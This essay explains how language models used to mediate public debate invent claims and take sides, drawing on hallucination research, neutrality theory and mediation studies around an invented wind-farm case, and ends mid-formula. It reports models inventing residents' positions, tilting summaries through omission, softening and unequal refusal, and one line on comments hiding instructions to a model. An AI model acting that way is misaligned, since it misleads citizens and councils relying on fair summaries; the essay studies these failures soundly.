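# Preventing invented claims and keeping political neutrality in a language model that mediates public debate

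## What a mediating model does and how it can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text in reply to an instruction. Public bodies, online platforms and researchers now use these models to mediate between people who disagree, or between citizens and the political sources they want to understand. A model used this way is a mediating model. It may summarise a consultation, draft a statement that a divided group can accept, or tell a voter where a party stands. It can fail by inventing facts or opinions, or by favouring one side.

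The main appeal of a mediating model is scale. A citizens' assembly typically seats between 50 and 200 people (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*), while an open comment period can draw thousands of submissions that officials struggle to digest. A language model can read all of them at a small cost per participant. Many voters also use chatbots on their own initiative. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI during the 2024 UK general election.

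### Four roles

Some mediating models draft group statements, texts meant to express what a group holds in common. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best-known of these models, the Habermas Machine. It turns participants' written opinions into many candidate statements and returns the one it predicts the group will rank highest. Summarising a public consultation is much the same work without the ranking.

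Other models facilitate a discussion as it happens. In March 2025 a Stanford team began using its platform DELiberationIO in Washington, D.C., where residents discussed AI in education. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), participants think about the topic alone, answer an AI agent's prompts for reflection, see how other people's opinions are distributed, and then enter a discussion for which the agent writes follow-up questions. *Beyond Moderation* describes the method behind that last stage, in which the AI also drafts consensus statements between rounds and proposes a focus for the next round. This gives the AI much more influence than older automated moderators have. The one on Stanford's *Online Deliberation Platform*, for instance, manages speaking queues and timed agendas, which leaves little room for inventing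 anything.

A third role is writing context notes. On the social network X, volunteers attach short explanatory notes to misleading posts, and language models now draft some of these notes. In this role the model corrects a disputed post in a few lines, using whatever evidence it can find. It does not represent a group.

Finally, models explain party positions to voters. Germany's *Wahl-O-Mat* and the Netherlands' *StemWijzer* have long matched voters to parties through fixed questionnaires. Newer tools such as wahl.chat answer a voter's question with a written explanation of a party's platform. Peters and colleagues describe the task as transforming a party, an issue and some source passages into an account of the party's position. The voter usually sees only this account, not the source passages.

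### A town debates a wind farm

We can compare these roles and their failures using one invented case. A developer wants to build a wind farm on a ridge above a small town. The council collects written comments from residents and asks a mediating model to draft a group statement.

The residents disagree about whether the turbines would ruin the landscape and whether the town should spend its money on the project or on something else. These are disagreements about values, and no study could settle them. The residents also disagree about whether house prices will fall, which is a question of fact, but the evidence is mixed. One group says that turbine noise causes cancer, which is false.

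The model's first draft reads well and covers the landscape, cost, house prices and noise. But the model also wrote that residents want the developer to set up a compensation fund for households near the turbines, although nobody asked for one.

The same town could also use a model in the other three roles: to run an evening meeting, add a note under a widely shared post about cancer, or explain what each party on the council has said about the project.

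### Why models invent claims

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these probabilities. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes the two stages in which developers build the model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In later training, developers adjust it to give helpful answers, often by rewarding the responses that people prefer. Unless someone connects the model to a search engine or a set of documents, the model doesn't look anything up as it writes. It produces a plausible continuation of the text, which can be false.

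This account explains how a model can invent claims, but not why models still do so after years of effort to prevent it. The most influential explanation for that is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). "Hallucination" is the field's usual word for an invented claim. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. Their argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

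The part about pretraining rests on a comparison between writing statements and sorting them. Since a model assigns every possible statement a probability, anyone can turn it into a sorter: accept the statements above some threshold as valid and reject the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

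V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. The term δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is also small, which leaves the sorting error. A model can learn to sort good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so if the date is not in the training text, the model cannot distinguish it from the wrong ones. This leads to a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

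This is bad news for a town council, because local facts are mostly one-off. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version published in *Nature*, gives town meeting notes as an example of a source whose details may appear only once. A model that writes about the wind farm without the planning documents has to guess such details, as it would have to guess a stranger's birthday.

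The theorem applies only to models straight out of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the view that invention is inevitable, since a model can always answer "I don't know". The theorem also leaves some inventions unexplained. Most academic publications appear in many places online, so the rule of thumb predicts few errors about them, but models are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of publications.

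The second part of the argument is that the standard tests developers use to compare models, called benchmarks, keep later training from teaching models to admit ignorance. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

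OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion piece, shows how this affects a ranking. On a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

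In an experiment added in the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, while the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%. A developer who cared about accuracy scores would still have reason to leave the check out, and the same was true for the other three models. This is good evidence that the usual scoring penalizes caution, but weaker evidence that scoring is the main reason models in use still invent things, because the experiment did not examine how companies make their training decisions.

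The argument accounts well for a made-up fact about the ridge or the developer, but less well for the invented compensation fund, because the model had every resident's comment in its input and lacked no information. A more likely cause is the influence of pretraining. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) notes that the documents a user supplies can conflict with what a model absorbed in pretraining. If writing about wind farms often mentions compensation, a sentence about it is a likely continuation of any summary on the subject, whether or not anyone in this town raised it.

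### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

The two invented claims just described need different checks. A text is faithful if it agrees with the sources or participants it reports, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. Crediting residents with an opinion none of them expressed is unfaithful, while a false statement about turbines is inaccurate.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, precisely define the distinction between faithfulness and accuracy. They break an answer into individual claims and compare each with a reference text. The answer is unfaithful if the reference does not support every claim. It is inaccurate only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific assertion that is untrue. An answer that includes a true detail the reference does not mention is therefore unfaithful but accurate.

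The researchers had people label 900 model answers for factual correctness, then asked other language models to label the same answers. For most pairings of judge and answering model, the automated labels moved closer to the human ones when the instructions described accuracy instead of faithfulness. A published "hallucination rate" can therefore depend heavily on whether the testers meant accuracy or faithfulness, and anyone who buys a mediating model based on that rate should ask which they meant.

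The opposite case also occurs. As *HalluLens* (2025) observes, a text can be consistent with its source and still be factually wrong. This matters more for a mediator than for a quiz. Valjakka and colleagues could treat a contradiction of the reference as an error because their reference answers came from established question sets. Residents' comments have no such authority. A sentence that contradicts the claim about cancer is correct. For a mediator, then, the two tests have to stay fully separate, and a sentence in the wind-farm draft can land in any of four places:

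| Sentence in the draft | Faithful to the comments? | Accurate about the world? |
|---|---|---|
| "Residents disagree about whether the turbines would spoil the ridge." | Yes | Yes |
| "Turbine noise causes cancer, so the turbines should stand further from homes." | Yes, to one group's comments | No |
| "Residents noted that turbines produce no power on windless days." (Nobody did.) | No | Yes, as to the turbines |
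| "Residents noted that turbines use more power than they generate." (Nobody did.) | No | No |

The demand for a compensation fund is a failure of faithfulness. A demand is neither true nor false about wind turbines, so checking it against an encyclopaedia or scientific study won't expose it. The only way to catch it is to compare it with the comments, which becomes laborious as their number grows. Tessler and colleagues raise this worry about a statement that combines 1,000 opinions, asking how anyone would know whether some of them were made up.

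How much weight each test deserves depends on the model's role. A voter who asks what a party thinks needs a faithful answer even if the party is mistaken, whereas a context note that faithfully repeats a false post is useless. A group statement has to pass both tests. This makes the cancer claim much harder to handle than the compensation fund, because deleting the fund wrongs nobody, while deleting the claim removes something that residents really said.

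### How a mediator takes sides

A draft can pass both tests and still favour one side, most simply through what it leaves out. If forty residents object to the wind farm, six of them because of the cost, a summary can leave out the six without saying anything false. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten public questions, tested 18 models as summarisers, and found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority views. The researchers scored the summaries with a small model they had trained on human ratings. Its scores correlated only moderately with those of human raters (about 0.48, against about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they tried), so the direction of the finding is more certain than its exact size.

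Emphasis depends on how much space each included point gets and where it appears. The draft could give the landscape three sentences and the cost half a sentence, or open with the supporters and leave the objectors to the end. In a live discussion, the facilitator's choice of the next question has a similar effect, because a group that spends its second round on house prices has less time to discuss the view from the ridge.

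A model can bias a text through loaded language, for example by calling the project's supporters "residents" and its opponents "activists". It can also do so by softening what people said, which is harder to notice. If opponents wrote that the turbines would be a "desecration" and the draft reports "some concerns about visual impact", the draft understates their objection. Peters and colleagues count both loaded language and softening as failures of impartiality, along with presenting a party's opinion as established fact. They found that the models they tested regularly toned down political language.

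Unequal refusal occurs when people ask the model for help and it helps one side more readily than the other. For example, it might polish a letter to the council for a supporter of the wind farm, but refuse the same request from an opponent or attach a paragraph of warnings to the opponent's letter. Each reply might look defensible on its own, but treating the two requests differently is biased.

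The same is true of unequal confidence. On house prices, where the evidence is mixed, a draft might state that prices "will fall" and add that supporters "claim" otherwise, or do the reverse. Peters and colleagues distinguish false certainty, which overstates what the evidence shows, from false uncertainty, which casts doubt on something clear. Their models did well when the evidence was clear and poorly when it was missing, vague or contradictory, so this kind of tilt is more likely on house prices than on the number of turbines in the plan.

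Participants are poorly placed to notice any of this. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) sums up recent trials of AI facilitators in live deliberation and reports that facilitation rarely improved consensus but quietly steered outcomes, and that people still widely preferred it. A resident who reads the wind-farm draft sees only that text. She would need to see the other comments to detect selection, and the replies her opponents received to detect unequal refusal.

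## What political neutrality can mean for a mediator

Judging a draft as slanted requires an idea of what a neutral one would be, and people mean different things by "neutral". Philosophers have mostly discussed neutrality in relation to the state. Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, complains that they readily take a stand for or against neutrality while remaining confused about what it is.

### Aim, procedure and effect

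A mediator can be neutral in one sense but not in another. It is neutral in aim if nobody who built or instructed it meant to favour a side. It is neutral in procedure if it applies the same rules to every side, and neutral in effect if its work helps or harms the sides equally.

Suppose the council wants only a fair summary of the wind-farm comments, and tells the model to put every comment into calm, plain language. The aim is neutral, and so is the rule, since it applies to everyone. But the effect favours the supporters, because their case rests on figures about income and electricity, which calm language barely weakens. The opponents' case rests largely on what the ridge means to them, and much of that is lost when the model replaces a word like "desecration" with a calmer one.

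Suppose that opponents of a project outnumber supporters four to one, and a councillor who wants the project proposes giving each side the same number of words. The procedure treats both sides alike, but she chose it to help one of them. Making the effect equal can require treating the sides differently. For example, the model could do more to tidy the opponents' arguments and keep their strongest phrases. Both sides might then be presented equally well, but a supporter who learned about the extra help would have some reason to call it bias.

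The encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political* suggests that the choice between neutral intentions and equal impact has to reflect the values that justify neutrality. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the purpose of neutrality, which they say is to keep a source legitimate and trusted on both sides. They therefore judge a response by whether people on opposed sides approve of it. This is a kind of neutrality of effect, but the effect is on readers' trust rather than on who wins the dispute. A model's refusal to answer can fail this standard even if it has no slant.

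### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no AI system can avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. Several of their premises also apply to human mediators.

Fisher and colleagues begin with the claim that nobody can handle a political topic without taking some kind of position. Even a commitment to neutrality affirms tolerance and civility, and so ranks some values above others. This is true, but people on both sides of a wind-farm dispute can value tolerance, and a mediator that relies on it doesn't join either side. Fisher and colleagues concede something close to this when they discuss alternative views. They say a neutral justification of political principles may be possible for anyone who accepts that it rests on values such as tolerance. Their opening claim has more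 force when one party rejects tolerance itself.

They add that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are also a political position. This is an argument against a mediator that recommends the midpoint between two sides. If half the town wants twelve turbines and the other half wants none, a draft that recommends six takes a position that perhaps no resident holds. The argument is much weaker against a draft that reports both demands and recommends nothing.

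Staying out of the matter doesn't help either, since inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. If a model declines to summarise the residents' comments, for example, the town may have only the developer's brochure to go on. The premise that inaction favours the stronger side is probably the hardest to answer, because it also challenges neutrality of procedure, since treating unequal parties identically can leave them just as unequal.

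Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody could confirm a system was neutral even if it were, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and an outsider can't be sure of anyone's true intentions. But a mediator could still be neutral without anyone being able to prove it. Their reasoning also covers only neutrality of aim and effect. Neutrality of procedure is easier to examine, because a tester can send a model matching requests from opposed sides and compare the replies.

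The remaining premises concern language models. Models can absorb biases from their training text and from the people who rate their answers. Because their output is partly random, a model could also be neutral on average and still give some biased answers, which matters to a town that receives only one draft. Still, Fisher and colleagues describe the complete removal of bias as an unsolved research challenge, which is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible.

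The argument refutes the claim that a mediator can be neutral in every sense and towards every conceivable party, but it doesn't show that all drafts are equally slanted.

### Approximations

Fisher and colleagues agree with that last point. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, some to the behaviour of a whole system, and one to all the AI systems that people use.

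| Applies to | Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may miss information they need |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model offers related facts without answering | The choice of fact can look like an endorsement |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Someone must decide which viewpoints are reasonable |
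| One answer | Output transparency | A label tells the reader that the answer is biased | The biased content still reaches the reader |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever is asking, and treats similar political topics alike | It cannot tailor an answer to the person |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | It can entrench what the user already believes |
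| One system | System transparency | The developer documents the system's leanings | A known bias can still sway people |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings coexist | Users face contradictory answers, and unsafe systems may spread |

Many of these approaches are of little use to a mediator. Refusal and avoidance leave the council without a summary. Reflective neutrality might suit a private assistant, but a group statement is one text that everybody reads. A council could approximate diversity by publishing drafts from several models, if residents were willing to read them all. The remaining approaches are reasonable pluralism, uniform neutrality and the two forms of transparency, which a council can combine.

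People can compare two drafts for slant without knowing what a perfectly neutral one looks like. This is one reply to an obvious objection to the whole list, which is that if no neutral point exists, it is unclear what a better draft gets closer to. If a draft leaves out the six residents who object to the cost, adding them makes it less slanted, and supporters and opponents can agree on that while disagreeing about what the ideal draft would contain. Judges of all kinds make comparisons like this without an ideal case to refer to.

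The impossibility argument rules out a single scale running from biased to neutral. Fisher and colleagues rate their eight approximations on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on control. Making a model more neutral in one respect can also make it less neutral in another. Refusals may keep single answers neutral, but unequal refusal biases the system as a whole. A developer who calls a new model "more neutral" should therefore specify in what respect.

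### What human mediators do

Human mediators have worked with these difficulties for much longer. Cobb and Rifkin (1991) argue in *Practice and Paradox* that neutrality happens in conversation and is not a trait of the mediator. They collected more than 30 sessions from community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts and interviewed 15 mediators. The mediators felt they needed some standard of fairness but could not name one.

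In 24 of 30 sessions, the second party to speak simply denied the first party's story. Cobb and Rifkin infer that one speaker often fails to establish a legitimate account of their own. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the mediator follows the rules perfectly. The figure describes how people talked, not how their disputes ended, so it is evidence of a disadvantage in the conversation but only weak evidence of one in the outcome. Still, it suggests a risk for written drafts. A statement that opens with the case for the turbines and then lists "concerns" puts the opponents in the position of the second speaker, even if it gives them just as many words.

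Ordinary techniques can also make mediators seem biased. According to *Disputing neutrality when mediation empowerment is perceived as bias*, this can happen when a mediator summarises people's stories or restates their positions unequally, and these are the main tasks of a mediating model. Mulcahy (2001), in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality*, draws on a study of community mediation to question whether mediators should aspire to neutrality, since the ideal may work against a fair process and outcome.

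Others think part of the problem comes from how the critics define neutrality. In related work, Rifkin, Cobb and a co-author divided neutrality into impartiality (roughly, favouring nobody) and equidistance (roughly, supporting each party equally), and argued that the two conflict. Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, disputes that equidistance belongs in the definition. Removing it may resolve the conflict, but the findings from the 24 sessions don't depend on that conflict.

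A different challenge comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others will do. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, asks when a party should believe a mediator who advises it to make a concession because the other side will otherwise fight. In Kydd's model, the party should believe this advice if the mediator is biased in its favor, but not if the mediator is impartial.

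In the model, one side is content with the current situation and has to decide how much to offer an opponent who may or may not be willing to fight. The mediator has some information about the opponent's resolve. A warning that the opponent will fight leads to a larger offer, which makes conflict less likely. An unbiased mediator who only wants to prevent conflict will therefore give the warning whether or not it is true. The parties know this, so they ignore the warning.

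The condition for honesty is easiest to see where the advised side will concede either everything needed for peace or nothing. If the mediator thinks the opponent would back down, telling the truth is better for the mediator than lying only when

h × β × g > (1 − h) × c

Here h is the probability that the opponent would back down, g is what the advised side keeps by not conceding, β measures how much the mediator shares that side's interest, and c is the mediator's own cost if conflict breaks out. For an unbiased mediator, β and therefore the left side are zero, so the mediator does better by lying whenever there is any chance of conflict. A mediator with some sympathy for the advised side can be honest. A mediator with too much sympathy also loses credibility, because it would hide a real threat to prevent a concession.

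Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 Russian officials told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin then went to Belgrade for talks with him. Russia was sympathetic to Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Two cases can't establish the theory, and Kydd cites a rival account of the second, in which Russia's preferences had already moved away from Milosevic's and the invasion threat mattered little.

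Kydd's model covers only one of a mediator's tasks, as he acknowledges, but it has an implication for language models built to find agreement. If such a language model told the wind farm's supporters that the opponents would go to court unless the developer dropped four turbines, the supporters couldn't tell whether this was an accurate report or a push towards a deal. The problem is less severe with a group statement, because residents can judge whether it expresses their own view, though they still can't check whether it reports everyone else's accurately.

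A mediator's credibility can come from the risk of being caught in a lie, as well as from sympathy. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model and argue that democratic states make more credible mediators partly because their media are more likely to expose a deception, and exposure would lose them public support. A council could create a similar check by publishing the residents' comments beside the model's draft.

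Trust can also come from a relationship. Wehr and Lederach (1991), in *Mediating Conflict in Central America*, studied talks between Nicaragua's Sandinista government and Indian leaders from the Atlantic coast. They contrast the "outsider-neutral", who has no connection to the parties, with the "insider-partial", who comes from within the conflict and whose authority comes from *confianza*, a personal trust that continues after the talks end. According to the magazine *For A Change*, the Sandinistas accepted the Moravian mediators because of good relationships built in the early 1980s. Wehr and Lederach found insider-partial mediators effective in combination with outsiders, and recommend teams that include both.

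It is uncertain how widely the idea applies. According to ICIP's *Internal and partial mediation*, Wehr and Lederach applied it to one region whose political culture they felt needed a different kind of mediator. A language model has no such relationship with a town and doesn't see its residents in daily life. A respected local person who checks the draft could supply some of what the model lacks.

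Stray and colleagues cite Kydd, and Cobb and Rifkin, for their view that neutrality exists to maintain trust on both sides. The mediation research supports trust as a goal more strongly than neutrality as the way to achieve it. Stray and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that future work could consider an AI that is openly aligned with one view but still broadly trusted.

### Proportional weight and equal space

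The original statement of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy gives editors who disagree a working rule, which is to present ideas and facts so that both supporters and opponents can agree. It describes complete agreement as impossible and aims for text that "essentially rational" readers can accept even if they differ. The policy also requires an article to give each significant viewpoint weight according to its support in reliable published sources, so a view found in few of them gets little space or none.

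A mediator can give each side equal space or give each view space in proportion to the number of comments that express it, and the two rules can produce different summaries. For example, a council might receive 100 comments on a wind farm, 60 for and 40 against, with six of the objectors mainly worried about the cost. In a 500-word summary, equal space gives each side 250 words. Proportional space gives supporters 300 words and opponents 200, including 30 on the cost.

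Neither result is obviously right. Equal space hides that one side is larger, and it becomes harder to defend as the imbalance grows. Proportional space can reduce a serious objection to half a sentence because few people raised it, and the people who send comments to a council may not represent the town. Wikipedia's editors weigh published sources instead of counting comments. That works for a question such as whether turbine noise causes cancer, but no published source can determine how much weight a resident's love of the ridge deserves. A mediator can reasonably weigh factual claims by evidence, but for values it needs another rule, such as including every distinct objection and stating how many people made it.

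Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, thinks the site has abandoned neutrality by rejecting "false balance" between competing views. He believes this means picking winners regardless of what the general population believes. His objection is reasonable when the dispute is about values, since experts have no special authority over what a town should care about. It is weaker on matters of fact, because a claim's popularity is little evidence that it is true.

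Even a detailed rule leaves much to the person or model applying it. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, turned Wikipedia's neutrality principle into an eight-part definition that includes proportional treatment of viewpoints, separation of facts from opinions, and an impartial tone. They had four language models use it to rate the same encyclopedia articles about politicians. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Anthropic's Claude rated 25% neutral. When the researchers repeated the test on a sample without the definition, about 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, which suggests that the wording of the rule mattered less than each model's own threshold for calling something biased.

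### Drafts and decisions

If a mediator can't be fully neutral, one response is to limit what it may do. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions. They argue that a democratic procedure has to give the losers a reason to accept the result. The losers of a majority vote can see the rule and the count, but nobody can inspect the calculation behind a language model's consensus statement, and running the model again might produce a different one. When the stakes are high, people also have a reason to manipulate the model, for instance by hiding instructions to it in their comments.

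Lazar and Manuali also worry that almost any summary gives more support to one side, and that the other side has a ready excuse to dismiss it if its accuracy can be challenged. Human officials make mistakes too, but the public can hold them accountable, and their individual biases tend to cancel out over many cases. A single model's bias can recur wherever governments use that model.

Lazar and Manuali are much more positive about the informal public sphere, where citizens talk, look for information and hold leaders to account outside official bodies. Models could moderate online content there, support discussion, and help people find and understand information. Lazar and Manuali admit that there is no sharp boundary between the formal and the informal. They also expect that models could eventually summarise public comments well enough to help governments, given better tests of what a democratic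 summary needs. The wind-farm summary is close to the boundary, since residents write the comments freely but the council uses the summary to decide.

One reply is that a mediator can be limited to drafts that people may reject, so that the residents or their council still decide by a vote that everyone can understand. Lazar and Manuali consider a version of this reply based on the Generative Social Choice experiment, in which 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". They answer that people would be more discriminating if more were at stake, that 16% saw a significant divergence, and that participants might have preferred some other set of statements. The second objection is weak, because a person who chose a lower rating need not have found the statement badly wrong. The third is stronger, because people can reject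 a draft, but the model's output still determines what they vote on.

The right to reject a draft therefore answers the objection about who makes the decision, but only partly answers the one about influence. Residents would have more control if they could amend the text or put forward a rival draft. Approval also doesn't establish that a draft is faithful to what residents said. They might vote for a compensation fund that none of them had asked for, and the council would then record it as their proposal.

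## Safeguards against invented claims

Residents can approve a draft that contains something none of them said, so a council also needs checks that compare the draft with the residents' comments. Because no single check is reliable enough, developers split the work into small steps and check as many of them as they can.

In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Small and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude on conversations from Polis, an online platform where participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. They found its summaries promising but warned that a model could misrepresent what participants had said. They also found that the limited amount of text a model could read at once made the results worse.

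### A guarded pipeline

A summariser with careful safeguards would go through nine steps. The sensemaking library from Jigsaw, an incubator within Google, is a useful comparison because its code is open and its methods are public. Jigsaw built the library for data in the Polis format and used it in a 2025 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table is based on Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, which covers the library's first version.

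| Step | In the library? |
|---|---|
| Number every contribution | Yes |
| Sort contributions by topic | Yes |
| Summarise each topic from its own statements only | Yes |
| Compute vote counts in code | Yes |
| Attach statement numbers to each sentence | Only in the sections on agreement and disagreement |
| Check quotations by exact match | Not documented |
| Test each claim for support with a second model | Only when the developers evaluated the library |
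| Abstain where support is missing | Only through a minimum number of votes |
| Let participants correct the draft | Not documented |

Numbering the comments makes it possible to identify each one in every later check. Jigsaw (2024) describes an input file with columns for each comment's text, its identifier, and its agree, disagree and pass votes.

The model then reads the comments in batches and assigns each to one or more topics, which in the wind-farm case might be landscape, cost, house prices and noise. Jigsaw reports that when the sorting is repeated, comments are assigned to the same topics about 90% of the time. That is fairly stable, but a comment on house prices that is misfiled under "cost" will be missing from the house-price summary, where readers would look for it.

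Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* explains that, for each subtopic, the library asks the model to summarise the themes using only the statements in that subtopic. This makes checking easier, because a council officer can compare a paragraph about noise with the dozen comments on noise instead of the whole consultation. The model then writes an overview from these summaries, not from the comments, so the overview is less well protected. If a summary contains an invented claim, the overview can repeat it and still match its source.

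Ordinary code should do the counting, because a language model writes "most residents" by predicting a likely phrase and may not have counted anything. The library's code picks out statements that show common ground or differences of opinion by their votes alone and ignores any with fewer than 20 votes, so two votes in favour of a statement can't become "broad support". But the library doesn't use votes to identify themes, so a theme can look prominent in the text without having much support.

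Statement numbers let a reader trace a sentence back to its source. In the library's report, readers can hover over a citation to see the original comment and its votes. Code can confirm that every sentence has a number and that each number belongs to a real comment. But it can't verify that the comment supports the sentence, and a model can attach a real number to an invented claim.

Quotations are easier to check. A few lines of code can search the cited comment for the quoted words and reject the quotation if they aren't there. This reliably catches altered or made-up quotations, but not misleading cuts. If a resident wrote "I'd welcome the turbines if they were ten miles away", the quotation "I'd welcome the turbines" would pass the check.

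Jigsaw later released a second version of the library, for free-text survey answers, in which Google's Gemini extracts representative quotations. Gemini then checks its own work for accuracy, unless the operator turns this off to save time or money. A self-check is better than nothing, but *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) cites design principles for such tools, one of which is that a model should not audit itself. A modified copy of the library, maintained by Cosla, also runs on models from OpenAI, Mistral and others, which would make it easier to have a different company's model do the checking. An operator could also check the quotations without a model, by testing whether each one exactly matches text in the survey answers.

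When a claim fails a check, the pipeline should abstain, for example by deleting the sentence or writing that the comments don't settle the point. The 20-vote minimum is a limited form of abstention. It withholds statements when there is too little evidence about their popularity, but it doesn't catch sentences that no comment supports.

The last step is to let participants correct the draft. With the Habermas Machine, people write critiques of the group statement and the machine revises it. The sensemaking library's second version has a "simulated jury" that predicts which propositions people would support, but the council can't learn from a prediction that someone has been misquoted. In Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, real participants voted on AI-written propositions, and more than 90% felt that the summary represented their opinions. This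 is good evidence that they were satisfied but weak evidence that the summary was accurate, because a person can recognise her own view in a summary without knowing that another sentence is invented.

According to Jigsaw, sorting and summarising about 1,000 statements cost less than a dollar in total in April 2025. Adding the missing checks would raise the cost of running the models, but that cost is unlikely to stop a council from using them. The time people spend reviewing the results is a bigger expense.

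### Checking one claim at a time

Testing for support is the most important automated check because it is the only one that compares the meaning of a sentence with its source. It usually tests one claim at a time. Suppose the draft contains the sentence "Residents near the ridge worry about noise and want a compensation fund." A checker that tests the sentence as a whole may pass it because the first half is right. A claim-level checker compares the claim about noise and the claim about the fund with the comments separately.

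*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to measure how faithful summaries are to the original conversations. One model splits each summary into single factual claims. Three other models then vote on whether each claim appears in the summary, since the first model could invent something while splitting. This step removed only 2,387 of about 1.1 million claims. Finally, a model compares each remaining claim with the original conversation and marks it as supported or unsupported. The summary's faithfulness score is the share of claims that the conversation supports.

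This score depends on how finely the checker splits the text. The sentence about noise and the fund is completely unsupported if it counts as one claim and half supported if it counts as two. Sarkar and colleagues point out that splitting can also remove context that a claim needs to make sense.

Sarkar and colleagues also object that "supported" covers very different things. They asked four commercial systems for a fictional company's quarterly revenue. The document plausibly supported all four answers, but one copied the figure exactly, another rounded it, and a third treated "revenue" as "total revenue" without saying so. Summaries of public comments vary in the same way. If a resident writes about turbines, "I can't sleep near a motorway, so I won't sleep near these", the sentence "one resident fears losing sleep" is a paraphrase, whereas "residents want the turbines further from homes"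 is an inference. A lenient checker would accept both. Sarkar and colleagues propose labelling each sentence by the kind of support it has, so readers know which ones to examine. They haven't yet built or tested these labels, but the idea suits a mediator well, because many disputes about a summary are about whether an inference was fair.

### How often summarising models invent

Zhou and colleagues had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations, including interviews, medical consultations and meetings. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 9.0% of claims were unsupported. For meetings, the closest match to a public consultation, the range was 2% to 7%. The models did worst on informal everyday chat. They had only a one-line instruction to summarise and no safeguards, so a system with safeguards should be able to improve on these rates.

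The models in that study date mostly from 2025, but newer ones aren't clearly better. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) quotes October 2026 results from a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara, where models must summarise passages without adding anything. The latest models from xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

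These figures look much worse than the 4% to 9% above, but they measure something else. Vectara counts the share of *summaries* that contain an invention, as *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains, not the share of claims. A single invented claim is enough to count against a summary. If a summary contains ten claims and each has the same independent chance p of being invented, the chance that the summary contains at least one invention is

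1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

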